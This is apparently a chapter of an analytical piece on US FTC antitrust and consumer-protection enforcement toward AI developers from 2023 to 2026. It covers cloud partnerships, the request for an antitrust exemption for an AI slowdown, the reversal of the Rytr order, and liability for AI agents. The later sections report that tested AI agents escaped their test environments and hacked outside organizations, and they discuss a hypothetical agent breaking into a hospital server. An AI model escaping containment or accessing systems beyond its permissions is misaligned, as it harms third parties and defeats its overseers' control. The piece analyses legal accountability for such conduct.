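| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Microsoft was exclusive cloud provider and held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before Amazon's second $4 billion investment | Non-voting shares; Amazon was primary cloud provider |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Non-voting shares |

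Cloud companies invested in AI developers, which promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' servers. According to reported figures, Anthropic had committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. These deals also limited the investors' risk. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could rent the servers to others or use them itself.

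To protect trade secrets, staff attributed many findings only to "at least one" company or partnership. One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it. Some cloud companies gained access to their partners' models and training methods, and one received weekly revenue figures. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and another called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. In return, the developers got discounted computing, technical help and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

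Staff identified three possible harms:

- **Access to inputs.** A cloud company might favor its partner when computing power or engineers were scarce. In 2023 one had written that it was unable to serve "a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods.
- **Switching costs.** Spending commitments, exclusive terms and specialized chips could tie a developer to one provider. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving 17 months later.
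- **Sensitive information.** A cloud company could use what it learned about its partner's technology and customers to build competing products.

Staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Khan was less guarded in the FTC's press release, where she said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", and expose sensitive information.

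Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the report but objected, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, to its chapter on possible harms. Holyoak joined him. He argued that a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that readers should skip the chapter or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He warned against rushing to regulate AI, which he thought might be the greatest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, but he also wanted the FTC to stop incumbents from using their control of AI start-ups to blunt it.

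Ferguson was right about the study's limits, since staff had not sent orders to the smaller developers that the partnerships might harm. But the chapter was not all speculation, because its account of start-ups that could not get chips in 2023 came from a cloud company's own records. Ferguson and Khan agreed on the basic danger. In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to examine the sector more closely.

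### Investigations without a complaint

Khan's FTC never filed an antitrust complaint over generative AI. The closest case came in December 2021, when the agency sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm. The companies abandoned the deal two months later, well before ChatGPT's release. The FTC's 2023 monopoly suit against Amazon was about online retail.

In 2024 the FTC reportedly investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection and opened a wider inquiry into Microsoft that included its cloud and AI businesses. Neither inquiry led to a complaint while Khan was chair, so her claim that existing antitrust law could handle market power in AI went untested in court. Unlike the consumer-protection claim, it also led to no settlements.

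### Too early or too late

Khan's opponents could say that there was nothing to sue over. The UK's competition authority opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and both Anthropic partnerships, and had closed all three by the time the FTC staff published their report. Neo-Brandeisians reply that by the time dominance can be proved, it is very hard to undo.

The market for models has since turned out to be more open than the staff feared. Three days after the staff report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and that November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon. The same month, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. By late 2026, without any FTC lawsuit, OpenAI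 and Anthropic were among the leading developers and competed directly with their own investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic could now choose among cloud companies for computing power, but still mostly among the same few, and the circular deals had grown much larger. Khan's concern about control of inputs has held up better than the prediction that each developer would be stuck with one supplier.

Other critics think antitrust acts too late. Bill Baer, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Too little, too late* that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. The FTC's case against Facebook's parent, Meta, supports their argument. The agency sued in 2020 over purchases Facebook had made in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 a judge ruled for Meta, finding that it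 no longer had a monopoly, if it ever had one, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

This is the stronger objection. The FTC can challenge a merger before it happens, but that power is less useful against unreported partnerships and hiring deals. Khan seems to accept part of the argument. In an October 2026 interview, she said that "Congress needs to legislate" on AI and compared AI to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

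### The request for an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation between competitors, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months and cause billions of dollars in damage. The reason for wanting an agreement is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

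AI companies proposed an antitrust exemption to both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add one to the annual defense bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit output. Good motives may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because antitrust law does not let competitors defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages even if the FTC does nothing. Such a suit, brought on behalf of subscribers on September 21, accused Anthropic,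 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Ferguson, by then FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let incumbents cooperate. He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Another senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

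Opposition also came from the anti-monopoly left. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" and argued that companies could hold safety talks in another way. Khan argued in an op-ed that officials already had plenty of laws to check the AI giants (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). In ABC News' account of her October interview, she did not discuss the antitrust exemption, but she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She probably would not trust them to set the pace of development among themselves.

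AI companies can still cooperate in some ways without an antitrust exemption. Competitors can usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests without much antitrust risk, provided they stay away from prices and release plans. The conflict arises when they agree to delay a model or cap its abilities, because the purpose of such an agreement is to restrain competition in that way. Khan's FTC made the boundary less clear in December 2024, when it joined the Justice Department in withdrawing the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, over the objections of Ferguson and Holyoak. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance.

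Ferguson's suspicion is a good argument against a broad exemption, under which the largest developers could decide how fast everyone's technology improves. It is weaker against a narrow exemption with government supervision and an end date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its oversight and to give them a defense against antitrust claims. Congress could also avoid the problem by setting limits itself, because a company that obeys a legal limit does not need an agreement with its rivals. But according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said in late September that it was not yet time for new laws, and Trump rejected an orchestrated slowdown. Without an exemption or a law, a developer that considers its next model too dangerous can delay that model on its own, but agreeing with rivals to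 delay theirs would risk antitrust claims.

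## What the Trump administration reversed, kept and reused, 2025–2026

President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chair of the FTC on January 20, 2025, and Khan left soon afterward. On March 18 Trump removed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of misconduct. The FTC Act lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in a case about the FTC. Both commissioners sued. Bedoya resigned in June, and in July a federal judge ruled that Slaughter's removal was illegal. The Supreme Court blocked that ruling in September by a 6–3 vote. It heard the case in December, and most of the justices sounded inclined to side with Trump.

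By then the commission had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, Broadband Breakfast reported. Under Khan, a 3–2 vote had at least come with written dissents, but now there was no Democrat to write one. The president could also fire commissioners at will, so they had little protection if he told them which companies to pursue or leave alone.

### The retreat on discrimination

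Within months, the administration gave up most of the 2023 agenda on discrimination. On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, which holds an organization responsible for a policy that harms one race or sex more than another, even if nobody intended it to. He told agencies to give such cases low priority and required several officials, including the FTC chair, to review pending ones, even those that relied on laws against unfair or deceptive practices. In September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. In November the CFPB proposed to end this liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

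The joint statement of April 2023 had depended on this kind of liability. An employer whose software rejects too many older applicants is now much less likely to face action by the federal government. It can still lose in court, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue age-discrimination claims on behalf of other people over 40 against Workday, whose software screens applicants.

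The FTC gave up less than the EEOC did. It had never tested in court its view that Section 5 forbids discrimination, and its case against Rite Aid rested on the company's false accusations against customers and its careless testing. The agency could bring a similar case today without the allegations about race.

Agencies also took down some of their old guidance. The EEOC removed its AI advice from its website in January 2025. Over the following months the FTC removed several Khan-era posts about AI, including one on the risk of consumer harm and one in favor of open-weight models. Removing the open-weights post is odd, because the Trump administration also supports open weights. Deleting a post does not change the law, but it makes it harder for a small company to find out how the agency has interpreted it.

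### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr order

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

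The FTC voted 2–0 on December 22, 2025, to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy called this the agency's first action under the plan. The FTC said that the 2024 complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

On the first ground, the commissioners largely adopted Ferguson and Holyoak's 2024 dissents. MediaPost's *FTC Vacates Order Against 'Deceptive' AI Firm, Cites Need For Speed* quotes them as writing that the complaint had "no allegations that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material". The complaint also did not allege that customers had created and used false reviews.

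The second ground depends on the first. In the FTC's *Rytr Order*, the commissioners reasoned that the restrictions on Rytr had no benefit for consumers because it had not broken the law, and that a restriction without benefits is an undue burden. They did not estimate what the order had cost Rytr or anyone else. The decision therefore offers little help to a company that did break the law and simply finds its order expensive.

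Supporters of the original order, such as Consumer Reports and Truth in Advertising, had already disputed the first ground in 2024, arguing that the tool would likely be used mainly for fraud. Their argument has some merit because the FTC only has to show that injury is likely. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thought the complaint did not meet even that standard because the FTC had not alleged that users posted any of the drafts.

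The complaint was weak on this point, but the commissioners could have narrowed the order instead of canceling it, since the rule they used also lets the FTC modify orders. Nobody in the proceeding had a reason to suggest narrowing it, because Rytr consented and waived its remaining procedural rights, according to Alston & Bird, and there was no Democratic commissioner to object. Because the company settled in 2024 and then consented to the reversal, the FTC did not have to defend its original theory in court or defend the reversal.

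This was the first action under the plan, so the other Khan-era AI orders had remained in place through the plan's first five months. The orders against Rite Aid and WW both required the companies to delete models, arguably a heavier burden on a developer than losing one of 43 writing tools.

### False claims about AI

Ferguson had supported the DoNotPay case as a commissioner, and the FTC made that settlement final in February 2025, soon after he became chair. In April it finalized a settlement with accessiBe, which dated from Khan's last weeks and required the company to pay $1 million. AccessiBe had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the usual accessibility standards for people with disabilities.

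New cases followed the same pattern. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the developer of the underlying model had trained it only on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53 percent. The settlement, which became final in August 2025, required Workado to have evidence for such claims and to notify customers, but not to pay anything.

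Also in August, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that would supposedly make sales and customer-service calls as well as a person could. Its customers were mostly small businesses and entrepreneurs, some of whom bought the right to resell the software. The FTC alleged that the company exaggerated what buyers would earn and often refused the refunds it had guaranteed, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The complaint closely resembled those against the online-store sellers in Operation AI Comply.

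A false accuracy rate is easier to prove than an unfair practice, and a case about a false claim restricts only what a company says. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, described pursuing false claims as the administration's approach. In the FTC's announcement of the Rytr decision, he opposed condemning a technology merely because people could misuse it and favored action against fraud. But a deception case would have been hard to bring against a company like Rite Aid, which made no claims to its customers about facial recognition.

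The FTC also continued to use its research powers. In September 2025 it opened a 6(b) study of companion chatbots and ordered seven companies to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) mistakenly credits this inquiry to Khan, who had left the agency months earlier.

### When following state law may deceive

Trump signed another executive order on December 11, 2025, this time against state AI laws. He told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. He gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of one that might force a model to produce false results.

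The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, it warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risked deceiving consumers. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explained that the problem is changing the outputs without telling users.

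The reasoning uses the ordinary test for deception. Suppose a state forbids discriminatory results, so a developer adjusts its software for ranking job applicants to stop it from favoring men. An employer who buys the software may believe the ranking reflects only the model's best estimate of each applicant's ability. If that belief is reasonable and affects the purchase, the developer's silence about the adjustment is a material omission.

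It is hard to tell which ranking is accurate. If the model learned to favor men because its training data came from a company that had rarely hired women, the adjustment may make its estimates more accurate. Developers also adjust every commercial model in many ways before release, so there is no natural output to measure a distortion against. And a reasonable employer in Colorado would probably expect software sold there to comply with Colorado law.

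The argument also does little to displace state laws. A developer can usually comply with both federal and state law by making the change and disclosing it, and courts are unlikely to find a conflict between laws that a company can easily follow at once. A policy statement, even a final one, would not bind courts.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected on broader grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth", and urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to its core work. Ferguson had raised a similar First Amendment concern in his Rytr dissent.

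Another critique, Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children. The *Washington Post* said that plan would turn the agency into a "national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. The comparison is also apt because the commissioners wrote the 1980 letter defining unfairness in response to the same backlash, to reassure Congress that they would not enforce their own ideas of good policy.

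In 2021, FTC staff warned that selling a racially biased algorithm could violate Section 5. In 2026, the agency proposed that correcting such an algorithm without disclosing the change might also violate it. No court has considered either interpretation, and a developer trying to follow both would have to correct the bias and disclose the correction. Comments on the proposal were due by July 31, 2026, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026).

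### Ferguson on AI agents

The administration began to talk more like Khan in September 2026. In the preceding months, AI agents that leading developers were testing had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Zweifel-Keegan observed in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that officials responded by repeatedly pointing out that existing laws apply to AI.

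Ferguson made the clearest such statement at a Reuters event on September 25. He objected to describing agents as if they were people because he thought companies could use that language to escape blame for what they caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan took this to mean that companies would need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

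This is compatible with Ferguson's dissent in Rytr. He refused to blame a supplier for what its customers might do, but a developer that runs its own agent in a test has no customer. The case is harder when a customer gives an ordinary instruction and the agent commits a crime to carry it out. On Ferguson's account, the person who "tells a tool to do something" is the customer, who may not have known of the danger. The developer is better placed to prevent the harm, but comparing the agent to a tool does not by itself make the developer responsible.

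Zweifel-Keegan also suggested that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House that month. Trump called the accord "morally" binding. Section 5 could give it some legal effect, because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers. The argument would be the same as in the Everalbum case, though the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

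### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The FTC had opened the inquiry that summer.

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. It uses these subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that it was considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told the public about safety with what they knew internally.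 The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its planned stock offering to investors that day. It had warned them that the government would probably continue to single it out, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

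### Khan's doubts

Khan repeated her "no AI exemption" line in a post on X on September 13. She wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She also proposed a less familiar use of Section 5, against developers that take dangerous risks knowing that rivals may feel forced to copy them.

For this she relied on *FTC v. Keppel*, a 1934 Supreme Court case. Keppel sold candy to children in packages that worked like a lottery, and more scrupulous manufacturers lost sales unless they did the same. The Court held that the FTC could forbid this as an unfair method of competition even though it was not a crime. The case is a good parallel to a race to release unsafe models, and a ruling against the most reckless company would not require any agreement among its rivals. But the FTC would need to identify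 a practice that responsible developers had wanted to avoid and that was costing them business, which is much harder for decisions about how long to test a model than for candy lotteries.

Khan welcomed the legal position more than the investigation. On October 4, in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), she said people should take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". Ferguson had said plainly that Trump decided what the agency did, and the administration had undone earlier settlements with companies. She guessed the investigation might be a way to keep political leverage, and found it hard to believe that executives who dined at the White House would soon get a credible subpoena from the administration.

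The FTC said it was looking for deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News, and a spokesperson later confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Khan was wrong to expect no serious demands, since the FTC sent them ten days after she spoke. Her concern about leverage is harder to dismiss, because Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's AI task force and a legitimate investigation can still be used to pressure a company. The best evidence against that concern would be a complaint that a court could examine, or a public explanation of why the FTC had decided not to bring one.

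### The problem of intent

In the same interview, Khan listed the laws she thought already covered rogue agents, including product liability, consumer protection, tort, public nuisance and the laws against breaching computer systems. The hacking laws are the weakest example. A few days before the interview, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that they were poorly suited to autonomous agents. He agreed that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. But to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, a person must "intentionally access" a computer without permission, as Zweifel-Keegan explained.

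Suppose a developer tells an agent to find security flaws in a test network, and the agent gets out and breaks into a hospital's server. The developer wanted it to hack something, but nobody intended it to enter that server. Ferguson's comparison with a tool does not solve this problem, because a burglar who uses a crowbar intends to enter the house.

Khan answered that a pattern of such incidents raises "very serious questions" if the company keeps developing agents in the same way without adequate safeguards. Such a pattern could help a prosecutor prove intent, since courts sometimes treat a result as intended if a person was practically certain that it would happen. After several escapes, a company might know that another was likely, but that is less than practical certainty, and even gross carelessness is not intent.

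Section 5 avoids the problem because neither deception nor unfairness requires intent. Khan compared the situation to the FTC's cases against companies that had failed to protect their customers' data. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency pursue one of these cases, against the hotel company Wyndham, under its authority over unfair practices. There would be a strong case that the hospital's patients couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, since they could hardly protect themselves from an agent they had never heard of. Weak containment also has little benefit beyond saving the developer time and money. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, and an attack might not qualify if the only harm was that another company lost money.

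The two laws also carry very different penalties. The hacking statute allows prison sentences, whereas a first violation of Section 5 usually brings an order about future conduct and no fine. Victims could sue for negligence without proving intent, but courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses, and they have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. Khan is probably right that some existing law covers most incidents of this kind, but it is less clear that any of these laws would deter a company with billions of dollars at stake.

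Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call the general problem "regulatory debt", which builds up when the government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. They want Congress to rework those laws and create an expert agency. The hacking statute, which Congress passed in 1986 with human intruders in mind, is a good example. Ferguson has said that new powers may be worth considering once existing laws prove insufficient, and Ohm has identified a place where an existing law probably is insufficient. Without waiting for a new agency, Congress could make developers liable for recklessly letting an agent break into a computer. It would need to word the change so that an ordinary customer who gave the agent a harmless task did not also become a criminal.
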